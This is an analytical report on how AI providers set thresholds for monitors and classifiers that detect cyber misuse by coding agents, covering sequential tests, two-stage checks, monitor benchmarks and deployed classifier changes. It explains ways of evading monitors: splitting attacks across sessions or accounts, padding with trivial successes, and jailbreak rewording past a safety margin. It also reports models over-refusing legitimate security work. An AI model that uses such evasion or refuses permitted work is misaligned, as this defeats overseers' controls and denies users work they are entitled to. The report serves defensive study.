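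The best known is the test developed by the statistician Abraham Wald. It multiplies the likelihood ratios of successive observations and compares the running product with two limits. Above the upper limit it declares an attack, below the lower limit it clears the user, and in between it waits for the next observation. If the designer wants a false-positive rate of at most $\alpha$ and a detection rate of at least $\beta$, the limits are approximately

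$$\text{upper} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad \text{lower} = \frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

Jung and colleagues applied the test to port scans. Scanners don't know which addresses are in use, so most of their connections fail. The researchers assumed that a connection succeeds 80% of the time for a harmless computer and 20% of the time for a scanner. Each failure therefore multiplies the ratio by 4, and each success divides it by 4. They set $\alpha$ to 1% and $\beta$ to 99%, which puts the upper limit at 99. Three failures in a row bring the ratio to 64, and a fourth brings it to 256 and triggers the alarm. In theory the test needs 5.4 connections on average to identify a scanner, and on real traffic from two laboratories it needed four or five.

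The test is that fast because the two groups' success rates are so far apart. If scanners succeeded 40% of the time, the average would rise to 11.8 connections. With the invented failure rates for coding sessions, 50% and 60%, the same formula gives about 224 runs. A 1% false-positive rate would still be far too high, because if 1 in 10,000 users is an attacker, it would block about 100 legitimate users per attacker. Cutting the rate to 0.01%, with 90% detection, would make about half of the flags correct. But it would take nearly 400 runs on average, and an attacker may well have a working exploit long before then.

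If the two groups behaved identically, like the tester and the criminal with the same exploit, every likelihood ratio would be 1 and the product would stay at 1 however long the test ran. *E-valuator* (2025), which uses a sequential test to predict whether an agent's run will end in a correct answer, states that scores carry no information when they have the same distribution in both groups.

Even so, a sequential test is better than a simple counter with a fixed limit. Jung, Schechter and Berger (2004) point out in *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* that fixed limits on failed connections can miss slow scanners, take too many observations or raise needless alarms, whereas a sequential test adjusts the number of observations to the strength of the evidence. Wald's test can also clear a user of suspicion. A success only resets a counter of consecutive failures to zero, so a developer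 whose tests mostly pass is treated no differently after the next few failures than one whose tests rarely do.

But an attacker can also exploit the credit for successes. Jung and colleagues note that a scanner could mix in connections to servers it already knows, and these successes would pull its score back down. This would be even easier in a coding session. With the invented failure rates, a successful run multiplies the ratio by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, which more than cancels one failure. An attacker who told the agent to run a trivial command after every real attempt would never reach the upper limit. An honest developer would have no reason to do this.

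Wald's test also assumes that a user is either an attacker or not from the first run to the last. But a thief may take over a developer's account, or an ordinary session may turn into an attack halfway through. CUSUM (cumulative sum) tests for such changes, and *SafeDream* uses it to keep a running total. The total cannot fall below zero, so a long harmless record does not offset what comes later. *SafeDream* credits the method to Page (1954) and cites Moustakides (1986) for the proof that it minimises detection delay for a given false-alarm rate.

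Delay is then a third quantity to trade. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same theory to detecting when a model starts to make things up in the middle of a text. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it gives a theoretical minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens (words or pieces of words). Its trained version of CUSUM took 11 to 13 tokens on the cases it caught, so actual delays can be much longer than the minimum even with a usable signal. In a coding session, the delay is the number of further runs the attacker gets, so a provider that raises the CUSUM threshold to block fewer developers also gives attackers more runs.

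Like Wald's test, CUSUM depends on how well the scores distinguish attackers from other users. If both groups' scores have the same average and spread, the alarm goes off equally often for both.

### What each error costs

A threshold with a precision of only 8% may still be right, depending on how bad a missed attack is compared with a wrongful block.

Let $p$ be the probability that a given session is an attack, $C_F$ the cost of a false positive and $C_M$ the cost of a missed attack. Flagging the session has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_F$, and letting it through has an expected cost of $pC_M$. Flagging is cheaper when $pC_M > (1-p)C_F$. Writing the odds $p/(1-p)$ as the prior odds $\pi/(1-\pi)$ times the likelihood ratio $L$ of everything the control has observed gives the rule:

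$$\text{flag when}\quad L > \frac{C_F\,(1-\pi)}{C_M\,\pi}$$

The table applies this to a base rate of 1 in 10,000, with invented costs in dollars.

| | Missed attack costs 10,000 | Missed attack costs 10,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrongful block costs 10** | Flag when $L$ exceeds 10 | Flag when $L$ exceeds 0.01 |
| **Wrongful block costs 1,000** | Flag when $L$ exceeds 1,000 | Flag when $L$ exceeds 1 |

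In the top left cell, a block delays a developer by a few minutes and a missed attack does moderate damage. A control with 8% precision would be easy to defend there, since for each attack it stops, it prevents 10,000 dollars of harm and blocks about 11 legitimate users, at a total cost of 110 dollars. If a block loses a team a day's work, the threshold rises a hundredfold. If the harm is severe, the threshold falls a thousandfold, so the control should flag sessions that look up to 100 times more typical of legitimate users than of attackers, which includes almost anything that touches on the subject.

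Anthropic's safety margin follows the same logic, though the company has not published a formula of this kind. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* attributes the strictness of Fable 5's filters to the underlying model, which Anthropic had considered too capable at hacking to release to the public. When the newsletter's writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", the system passed the question to a less capable model, though a later attempt got a normal answer. The example concerns biology rather than hacking, but it shows that a strict request-level filter can flag even harmless questions.

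The rule also clarifies what critics and providers disagree about. The cost of a missed attack should include only the harm that a block would have prevented. If half of the blocked attackers switch to an open model and do the same damage, $C_M$ is half as large and the threshold should be twice as high. This is why Tim Becker's complaint that attackers host their own models matters. Blocking a security researcher, meanwhile, does more harm than wasting her afternoon if the flaw she was looking for stays open and a criminal finds it. Both arguments call for a higher threshold on security work. Anyone arguing for a lower one has to show that attackers depend on the provider's model, or that the worst attacks are bad enough to outweigh everything else.

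There is no reliable published estimate of the harm from a missed attack or from a blocked user, and plausible guesses at the harm of a serious attack can differ by a factor of 1,000. The threshold is calculated from these estimates, so it is uncertain too, and the formula alone cannot settle the dispute.

A provider probably needs more than one threshold, because the harm from a false positive depends on the response and the user. Switching a user to a weaker model does less harm than suspending them, so a provider can justify it on weaker evidence. A quick appeal also reduces the harm, at least for users who win. An investigator responding to an active break-in loses much more from a block than a hobbyist does. The provider chooses the threshold, but users bear the harm from false positives and the victims of attacks bear the harm from misses. Either error affects the provider mostly through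 lost customers, bad publicity or regulators.

### Two-stage checks

A provider can also check for misuse in two stages. The first check takes little compute and runs on everything, and a more capable model then reviews only what the first check flagged. The first check can have a low threshold because its flags alone don't block anyone.

Suppose the first stage catches 95 of the 100 attacks and flags 5% of legitimate sessions, about 50,000 of them. Attacks then make up about 1 in 530 of the sessions that reach the second stage, compared with 1 in 10,000 of all sessions. The second stage catches 95% of the attacks that reach it and wrongly flags 2% of the legitimate sessions. Together the stages detect about 90% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the same figures as the control in the first example, though each stage alone has a much higher false-positive rate.

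*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system of this kind at Anthropic, though it evaluates exchanges rather than sessions and covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons rather than cybersecurity. The first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that uses the model's internal activations as it writes. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a separate language model evaluates the exchange, and the final score combines the two. During a month of shadow deployment, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on it, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system would have refused 0.05% of queries. The second stage therefore cleared about 109 of every 110 escalated cases.

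The 0.05% is a refusal rate, so it includes any real attacks that were refused. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes another guardrail system, warns that block rates are not estimates of false-positive rates, because those require independently labelled cases. Still, if nearly all queries are legitimate, the false-positive rate per query cannot be much above 0.05%.

Anthropic uses a similar arrangement for cybersecurity on Claude Opus 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. A probe screens every request, a second model evaluates the input and output of whatever the probe flags, and flagged exchanges fall back to Claude Opus 4.8. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a developer's own files can trigger them. As described, both stages evaluate individual exchanges rather than the whole loop.

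A second stage helps more when its mistakes differ from those of the first. If both models react to the same alarming words, the second might confirm half of the first one's false positives instead of 2%, and the combined false-positive rate in the example would be 2.5% instead of 0.1%. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempted attacks, the scores of their probe and a separate classifier were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and that combining the probe with a classifier improved detection. For security workers, the first stage may offer no protection. OpenAI's first-stage classifier for Astra selects messages by topic, so it should pass all of a penetration tester's messages to the second stage. Whether the tester is blocked then depends on the second model alone, which has no access to the tester's authorisation either.

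Using two stages adds misses, because attacks that the first stage clears never reach the second, and the second can wrongly clear attacks that the first flagged. In the example, the first stage misses five attacks and the second misses about five more. To limit this, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of an early two-stage version so that the first stage flagged the vast majority of known attacks. Hired testers broke through that version at about the same rate as a single-stage system, with 0.0088 against 0.0089 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts. These rates rest on only five and two successful attacks, and the two-stage version used newer classifiers, so the test could easily have failed to reveal a modest loss in detection.

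More review doesn't always reduce errors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade in which a probe classifies the clear cases and passes only those close to its threshold to a larger model. Passing on more cases reduced the overall error up to a point, then increased it, because the larger model's errors replaced correct classifications by the probe. The differences between many of the settings were within the margin of error.

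For an execution feedback loop, the most serious gap is a first stage that evaluates each request alone. An attacker who keeps every step mild never triggers it, so the session never reaches the second model, even if reading the whole session would have made the attack obvious. *SafeDream* instead starts a further check when its running total of suspicion enters a "gray zone" below the alarm threshold. The developer fixing a network scanner would end up in the gray zone too, but would face only a further check at that stage, not a block.

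## How well monitors judge whole agent sessions in tests

A monitor that reads the whole session should be more likely to catch a patient attacker than one that judges each message alone. Tests support this but also show false-positive rates that a large service couldn't accept. The tests reveal little about penetration testers and exploit developers, because none of the three experiments below separates authorised security work from attacks.

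### Single messages and whole sessions

Pramod and colleagues built about 6,200 simulated agent sessions and ran 17 monitor configurations on them. The sessions most relevant to misuse contain decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful goal into requests that look harmless individually. The researchers took 582 harmful goals, already split into requests, and 583 ordinary multi-step tasks from an earlier dataset. An open model, Gemma 4, wrote the agent's side of each conversation and generated the output of every tool, so no code ran. The researchers also made a harder version of each harmful session by mixing in benign requests.

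Most of the monitors are language models that give a suspicion score from 1 to 10 as the session runs. The table shows four of them, all running on Gemma 4, with thresholds set to flag at most 10% of benign sessions. AUC is the probability that a random harmful session gets a higher peak score than a random benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Harmful sessions flagged | First flag at the right time |
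|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
| Whole conversation so far, judging the intent behind the tasks | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
| Whole conversation so far, judging the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations that another model call picks from the conversation | 0.953 | 93% | 50% |

In this test, access to the earlier conversation raised attack detection from 78% to at least 93% under the same cap on false positives. The intent monitor also had a higher AUC than the single-message monitor on all nine models that ran both.

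### The harm window

The last column of the table measures timing. Pramod and colleagues argue that a monitor should flag an attack neither long before the agent does anything harmful nor after the damage is done. In one of their sessions, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It then collects passwords from the replies and logs in to the company's portal, and at message 68 it emails the stolen data to the attacker. The harm window of this session runs from message 25 to message 68. In general, the window is

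$$W = [E,\ O_{\text{exec}}]$$

where $E$ is the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful, and $O_{\text{exec}}$ is the tool call that carries out the overall goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window, which has a median length of 10 messages in the decomposition attacks.

The best monitor in the table timed its flag correctly in only half of the harmful sessions, and nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. Flagging early is a less serious fault in a misuse control, because the user in these sessions really is an attacker and a provider might be glad to stop him at message 14. The researchers examined 21 early flags and found that 18 fell on preparation, such as drafting the phishing message or searching for a target's credentials. Two fell on steps that were already harmful. Only one was clearly premature, on a first step in which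 the agent read its own operator's mailbox.

But early flags matter more if the monitor also flags legitimate users early. Companies hire testers to send fake phishing emails to their staff, and these testers would draft the same message at the same point as an attacker. A control that acts on preparation loses any evidence from later steps that could distinguish the two.

The window is also hard to locate. A language model chose where each window started, and it found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 harmful sessions, so the researchers left those out of the flag rates. A model from another company independently labelled 40 sessions and picked exactly the same message in 27.

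### Thresholds chosen in advance

The results in the table are optimistic in one respect, because Pramod and colleagues chose each threshold after seeing the scores of the benign sessions on which they measured false positives. An operator has to choose it beforehand. When the researchers did this, using 58 other benign sessions and aiming for a 10% false-positive rate, the monitor that judges the latest action flagged 13% of benign sessions, and its share of well-timed flags fell from 43% to 21%. The quotation monitor, which ran on a different model, Qwen3.6, flagged only 1.3% of benign sessions but caught 54% of attacks, compared with 86% when the threshold was chosen afterwards.

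So an operator with a small sample of legitimate sessions can badly miss its intended false-positive rate in either direction. A larger sample should help with that, but not with the many benign sessions that receive the monitor's highest scores. With a false-positive cap of 2% instead of 10%, five of the six combinations of Gemma's three main monitors and the two attack types had no usable threshold. The researchers could only switch those monitors off or flag more legitimate sessions than the cap allowed.

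Claude Haiku 4.5 gave whole-number scores, so raising the threshold by one point could change the results sharply. At a threshold of 9, its two whole-conversation monitors flagged about 14% of benign sessions. At 10, they flagged none and still caught 55% of attacks. That is the study's most encouraging result for legitimate users, but it rests on roughly 130 benign sessions. A monitor that flagged 2% of benign sessions on average would still have about a 7% chance of flagging none in a sample that size.

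### Alarming text in harmless sessions

In the benchmark's other type of attack, prompt injection, someone other than the user plants a malicious instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email. The benign sessions here also contain the planted instruction, but the agent ignores it and finishes the user's task. They resemble the system audit that printed a 17,000-line blocklist, in that the alarming text came from a tool and the user did nothing wrong.

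On Gemma 4, the intent monitor flagged 63% of these harmless sessions even at its strictest usable threshold. The monitor that judges the agent's latest action caught 99.7% of the successful injections while staying under the 10% cap. Both monitors read the same conversation, so the difference comes from what each one judges.

This suggests a simple way to reduce false positives for incident responders and malware analysts, whose sessions contain a lot of other people's attack code. A monitor should flag them less often if it judges what the agent does with the code rather than how sinister the conversation looks. The improvement would probably be smaller than in the benchmark, because a malware analyst's agent works on the code instead of ignoring it. It would not help a penetration tester whose agent runs the exploit.

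### Refusal twins

Pramod and colleagues also made "refusal twins" to test whether monitors respond to harmful actions or to harmful-sounding conversations. Each twin copies a harmful session up to a chosen point, where the agent refuses to continue. In the most telling version, the agent refuses at the first harmful step, so it never does anything harmful. The table shows how many of these 548 twins each monitor flagged, with thresholds set to flag at most 10% of ordinary benign sessions.

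| Model running the monitor | Current message only | Whole conversation, latest action | Whole conversation, intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 28% | 47% | 95% |
| Qwen3.6 | 28% | 36% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 32% | 35% | 82% |

On most models, the monitors that judge actions flagged between 28 and 48% of twins. Nearly all of these flags were for the preparation before the refusal, and almost none were for the refusal itself. The intent monitor, however, gave the refusal an average score between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10 on nine of ten models, because an agent that declines a task for looking like fraud seems to confirm that the user is planning fraud.

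The researchers count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. But the user in a refusal twin was pursuing a harmful goal, and a provider could reasonably want to know about it. The 28 to 48% figure therefore doesn't measure how many innocent developers a monitor would flag.

The intent monitor's reaction to refusals could still harm innocent developers, because models sometimes refuse legitimate requests, as they did with the student defence teams. If a model wrongly refuses a request and cites hacking as the reason, an intent monitor that reads the refusal may raise the suspicion score of the whole session. No one seems to have tested this, but a designer could reduce the risk by hiding the agent's refusals from the monitor or telling it not to count them as evidence.

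### Signals from several accounts

An attacker can also evade a session-level monitor by splitting an attack across sessions. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* tested this with attacks that divide one hacking task among separate conversations and present each piece as ordinary engineering. A monitor that caught essentially every single-conversation attack at a 5% false-positive rate per session caught the split attacks far less often.

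The defence is the cross-account monitor described earlier. Once enough weak signs of misuse have built up across a group of similar conversations, a language model reviews the most suspicious ones together. The researchers compared it with a monitor that reads a single conversation. They hid attacks among harmless records from coding agents and web chats, with 10 or 100 benign conversations for each harmful one.

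| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attack campaigns caught | Benign conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Single conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Single conversation, more sensitive | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Cross-account, more sensitive | 85.0% | 4.30% |

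The cross-account monitor does better in both streams. At a detection rate of 85% in the larger stream, it refuses fewer than half as many benign conversations. But as benign traffic grows, it has to refuse a larger share of benign conversations to catch a similar share of campaigns, probably because more harmless conversations happen to resemble pieces of an attack. In the smaller stream, it could catch about 87% of campaigns while refusing 3% of benign conversations, but in the larger one it had to refuse 4.3% to catch 85%.

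According to the study, the advantage over the single-conversation monitor also narrows as benign traffic grows, but the figures in the table don't show this clearly. The lead is between 6 and 12 percentage points in the smaller stream and about 11 in the larger one, at different false-positive rates. A service with one harmful conversation in 10,000 would have 100 times as much benign traffic per harmful conversation as the larger test, and nobody has shown what the advantage would be there.

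Pooling evidence across accounts should help legitimate users in one way, because the language model that reviews each group is instructed to treat repetition within one session as weaker evidence than similar activity across several. A developer who runs the same failing test forty times should therefore look less suspicious than she would under a control that only counts repetitions. The researchers also found that the share of harmful requests that the monitor flagged rose early in a conversation but did not keep rising after that. They did not report whether the same holds for harmless requests. If it does, a long debugging session would not become steadily more suspicious.

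Legitimate teams could be wrongly flagged more often than individuals. Thirty students who do the same hacking exercise from separate accounts, or five testers who divide up one authorised job, produce the pattern that the monitor treats as strong evidence of an organised attack. The study did not test such teams. It found that an early version of the monitor had too many false positives because ambiguous conversations stayed in its memory for too long. The researchers then removed duplicates and showed the reviewing model only the most suspicious conversations in each group.

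### False alarms on matched pairs

The first two experiments mostly compare attacks with ordinary traffic, which are easy to tell apart. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test. It contains 1,505 pairs of answers, and in each pair one answer contains misbehaviour and the other is a benign answer to the same task. For example, a pair might contain an insecure and a secure version of the same program. Yang, Hu and colleagues asked 22 language models to identify the bad answers. The misbehaviour is by the model that wrote the answer, such as writing insecure code, giving in to a misleading hint or cheating on a test, so the results bear on user misuse only indirectly. Most of the pairs are also single answers, not sessions with an agent.

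Models that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms, with a moderate correlation of −0.54 across the 22 models. This correlation compares different models rather than one model at different thresholds. Because it is only moderate, some models could still beat others on both errors, and a few did.

For four of the models, the researchers report how error rates changed when the monitor had to quote evidence for its verdict. Each entry lists the share of bad answers missed, then the share of benign answers wrongly flagged.

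| Monitor | Verdict only | Verdict with quoted evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% / 32% | 25% / 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% / 41% | 13% / 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% / 36% | 7% / 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% / 39% | 20% / 36% |

Three of the four monitors raised many more false alarms when instructed to show evidence. Yang and colleagues suggest that the instruction encourages over-interpretation when an answer contains explicit, easily quotable text about misbehaviour. Security work is full of such text, so a provider should test an evidence requirement on security researchers' sessions before relying on it to protect them from false alarms.

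These false-alarm rates, from 32 to 58%, are far higher than in the other two experiments. The tasks differ, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but harder benign examples are probably part of the reason. If so, the 10% cap in Pramod and colleagues' tests, where the benign sessions are ordinary tasks, is a poor guide to how often the same monitors would flag a penetration tester.

Training can reduce both misses and false alarms, but only for the kind of misbehaviour it covers. Yang and colleagues trained a small open model on examples of safe and unsafe code. On new examples of the same kind, its miss rate fell from 59% to zero, with a false alarm rate of 3%. But the trained model missed 86% of cases of code written to cheat its tests. A provider might achieve a similar gain on plain errors, such as mistaking an audit for an intrusion, if it had enough examples of legitimate security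 work.

### Gaps in the test data

Even the best of these false-positive rates is far too high for a service with few attackers, as the base-rate examples showed. Deployed controls may perform better, because the researchers mostly prompted general-purpose language models. A purpose-built monitor might come closer to the low refusal rate of Anthropic's weapons classifiers, though those judge single exchanges.

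The benchmark of Pramod and colleagues is also too small to show whether a monitor's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. Their main comparison measures false positives on 525 benign sessions, so a monitor with a true rate of 0.1% would flag, on average, about one session every two times the test was run. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 benign sessions with no flags. The larger stream in the cross-account study could contain 27,200 benign conversations, which is enough, but the lowest false-positive rate in that study's main comparisons is 1.47%.

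A larger benchmark would still give wrong results if its labels didn't suit the purpose. The cross-account study, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, takes its attacks from capture-the-flag tasks, security exercises in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. Students often do these exercises legally. The paper explains that it treats them as disallowed to test monitors on realistic tasks, and that it isn't claiming models should refuse them. Its instructions to the reviewing model include a warning that the policy can over-block legitimate defensive work.

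The harmful conversations come from security exercises and the benign ones from coding and web-chat records, so a monitor could score perfectly by flagging all offensive security work and nothing else. Such a monitor would also block every penetration tester. The study shows that a monitor can find hidden security work in a stream of other work, but not that it can distinguish authorised from unauthorised security work.

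Other tests also leave this question unanswered. *Defensive Refusal Bias*, the study of the student competition, covers authorised defenders but measures the models' own refusals. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) includes nine tasks that direct agents to probe real websites without permission, and checks whether the agents refuse. Combining the two wouldn't produce a fair test, because a monitor could tell the groups apart by the type of task alone, without assessing authorisation. RMCBench and RedCode, two of the collections covered by *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), also measure how often models refuse malicious or risky requests.

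Benchmarks of penetration-testing skill could supply the missing legitimate cases, but they aren't designed to measure wrongful blocks. *PentestEval* (2025) recorded 6 refusals in 648 attempts to write or revise an exploit, reran those attempts and left the refusals out of its scores. Excluding them makes sense when measuring skill, but they would matter to a tester on a deadline. Models can also be too easily persuaded. In the 400 runs of *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a single follow-up prompt about authorisation was enough to overcome every refusal of supposedly authorised testing.

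None of these benchmarks pairs authorised and unauthorised versions of the same security task, though such a set may exist elsewhere. A useful one would need evidence of the owner's consent that is visible to the monitor and that an attacker can't fake just by typing a claim. Otherwise the agent's behaviour could be identical in both versions, and no monitor could tell them apart.

None of the three experiments compares long, failing debugging sessions with attacks. The coding-agent records in the cross-account study come closest, since agents that fix software often have to try again, but the study doesn't report false positives by the number of failed runs. A proper test would match harmless and harmful sessions on length and number of failures. Otherwise, a monitor could score well by treating repeated failure as a sign of an attack, and would wrongly flag a developer who keeps failing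 to fix a date parser.

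## What happened when deployed thresholds were moved

Anthropic revised the deployed classifiers that guard its models against misuse for hacking at least five times between April and September 2026, and usually described both a benefit and a drawback. These classifiers judge requests and exchanges, not sequences of code runs. The changes therefore show how stricter or looser settings affect people who write and debug software, but not how a loop-level control would behave.

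Anthropic doesn't publish the score thresholds its classifiers use, so "moving the threshold" here also covers cases where the company changed the list of activities to block or retrained the classifier. A developer would notice only more or fewer interruptions, whichever change was made. But lowering a score threshold can only add false positives, while retraining can also remove them.

### A trial on Opus 4.7

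Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, came with safeguards that blocked requests suggesting prohibited or high-risk cybersecurity work, according to a footnote in Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*. The model was less capable at hacking than Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* describes Opus 4.7 as the first model on which the company tested the new safeguards, before a broader release of Mythos-class models.

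The news site ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that what it learned from real use would help it work towards that release. The burden fell on security professionals, whom Anthropic invited to apply for verification if they wanted to use the model for vulnerability research, penetration testing or simulated attacks.

The harm that Opus 4.7 could do was therefore only part of the case for blocking. Anthropic was also learning from the blocks, at the expense of its users' time. That can justify a stricter threshold than the harms from false positives and missed misuse would suggest, provided that the lessons lead to fewer wrongful blocks later. Two months later, the company did have a stronger model on general release, but with a stricter filter.

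### The safety margin on Fable 5

That model was Fable 5, launched on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's classifiers block requests that are clearly harmful, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as looking for vulnerabilities. A safety margin extends the block to requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

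A wide margin reduces ordinary misses and also protects against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. As an invented example, suppose that a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, that every harmful request would normally score above 80, and that a clever rewording lowers any score by 15 points. With a threshold of 75, an attacker can reword a request that would have scored 85 so that it scores 70 and gets through. A threshold of 55 blocks every reworded harmful request, because they all still score above 65. But it also blocks every honest request that scores between 55 and 75.

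The margin does not protect against a rewording that lowers scores by 50 points, because even a request that deserves 100 would then score below 55. Anthropic is most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour, and said on 30 June that nobody had found one for Fable 5.

Anthropic expected the false positives to frustrate users, but says it accepted them to make the model's other capabilities widely available. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic released only to a small number of trusted partners, so the alternative to a wide safety margin may have been no public release. For a developer who rarely works on security, a strong model with occasional interruptions is better than no access. A penetration tester gains much less, because the classifier blocks the work she would want the stronger model for.

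### The classifier of 30 June

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only requests within the safety margin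 and had allowed routine defensive work.

Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway, working with the government. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

The 99% detection rate is for one technique, so it is weak evidence about attacks in general. Anthropic expects people to find many more minor jailbreaks. It also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. That finding is reassuring about Fable 5, but it doesn't show how much the new safeguards improved on the old ones.

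On Anthropic's evidence, blocking this technique prevented very little harm, because an attacker could get the same vulnerabilities and the same demonstration from several other models. Fable 5 even passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which could also identify the flaws, so the attacker gets a similar answer from the same service unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request. If a threshold is set by weighing the harm that blocking prevents against the harm to legitimate developers, stopping this technique would justify blocking hardly any of them.

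That conclusion calls for caution because Anthropic was assessing a failure of its own product while it wanted the controls lifted, and its post doesn't include Amazon's assessment of the severity. A bypass that yields only routine work today could also help an attacker find where the classifier is weak. But this one would score low on capability gain under the jailbreak rating system Anthropic proposed in the same post, since weaker models can do the same work. The other criteria are how many different attacks a jailbreak enables, how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. Anthropic wants to use these ratings to decide how strongly to respond.

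The larger gain was probably that people could use Fable 5 again, after almost three weeks without it. Anthropic doesn't say that the government required the new classifier. If the government did, the alternative to more false alarms was no Fable 5, and most developers would surely take the false alarms. The extra false alarms would then have more to do with the government than with attackers. One publicised miss led to Anthropic losing its newest product for weeks, whereas a wrongful block typically leads to a complaint. A provider in that position has an incentive to set its thresholds lower than the harm from attacks would justify.

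Anthropic did not quantify the effect on developers. Even a small increase in false positives could matter in an execution feedback loop, since small error rates per request add up over a long session. Anthropic's policy clearly permits routine debugging, so flagging a session that consists of it is an error.

On the published evidence, the change looks too weak a defence against attackers to justify its drawbacks, though it may well have been justified as a way to restore access. Anthropic's later decisions lend some support to the first judgment. On 24 July it allowed all users of a new model, Opus 5, to look for vulnerabilities in source code, and on 1 September it did the same for Fable 5.1, the more capable successor to Fable 5. Anthropic doesn't say whether the Amazon researchers worked from source code. If they did, Anthropic was blocking work in June that it allowed on a stronger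 model about two months later.

### Looser settings on Opus 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 says that the model's safeguards should block the same kinds of exchange as Fable 5's, except that anyone may use Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The classifiers still block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled binaries. Anthropic says the change lets professional engineers and hobbyists write safer software, but concedes that the remaining block hinders people who have innocent reasons for examining a binary.

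This rule avoids part of the authorisation problem, because a classifier can detect pasted source code even though it can't determine whether the user owns the program. Attackers often have only the binary of a commercial product, while its developers have the source. The signal is weak for open-source software, which anyone can download, and it works against security researchers hired to test a closed product.

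Besides changing the rule, Anthropic made its classifier less likely to block work that its policy already allowed. It sampled cybersecurity traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8, had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, and compared how often each classifier blocked them. Opus 5's classifier blocked far fewer than Fable 5's, and it caught nearly as many of the attacks in a separate set of harmful examples. This suggests that much of the strictness of Fable 5's classifier wasn't needed to catch known kinds of attack, although the model that picked out the defensive sessions couldn't verify authorisation any better than the classifier could.

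Anthropic also tested Opus 5's safeguards against an automated attacker. The attacker could make up to 400 calls, learned whenever it was blocked, and could return to an earlier point in the conversation to try another approach. Its success rate was very low and similar to the rate against Fable 5. This test resembles an attacker's execution feedback loop more closely than a list of single requests does, but it doesn't include an honest developer who retries just as persistently.

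Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says the company expects these classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. It compares the safeguards to those on Opus 4.8, with stronger protection on a narrow range of cyber tasks, while the system card compares them to Fable 5's. The two comparisons are compatible if the first describes how often users will notice the safeguards and the second describes which activities they target. In that case, most of the 85% reduction would come from allowing source code examination and from a smaller margin, since penetration testing and exploit generation remain blocked.

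A model's hacking ability helps explain why Anthropic used different margins. The next table gives results from the two system cards for tests run with safeguards switched off. In the first test, a model tries to turn known Firefox crashes into working exploits, and in the second, it tries to find flaws in open-source programs.

| Model | Working Firefox exploits in 250 attempts | Open-source tests in which it found a flaw |
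|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 22 | 38.5% |
| Opus 5 | 131 | 79.4% |
| Mythos 5 (the model behind Fable 5) | 221 | 80.0% |
| Mythos 5.1 (the model behind Fable 5.1) | 245 | 78.7% |

Opus 5 finds flaws about as well as the Mythos models but is much worse at exploiting them. If the harm comes from exploiting flaws, a missed attack using Opus 5 does less harm, and a higher threshold makes sense. But in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks on company networks, an early version of Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5, and the institute judged the two similarly capable of attacking small, poorly defended networks from the inside. The case for a higher threshold on Opus 5 is weaker for that kind of attack.

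### A wider margin on Fable 5.1

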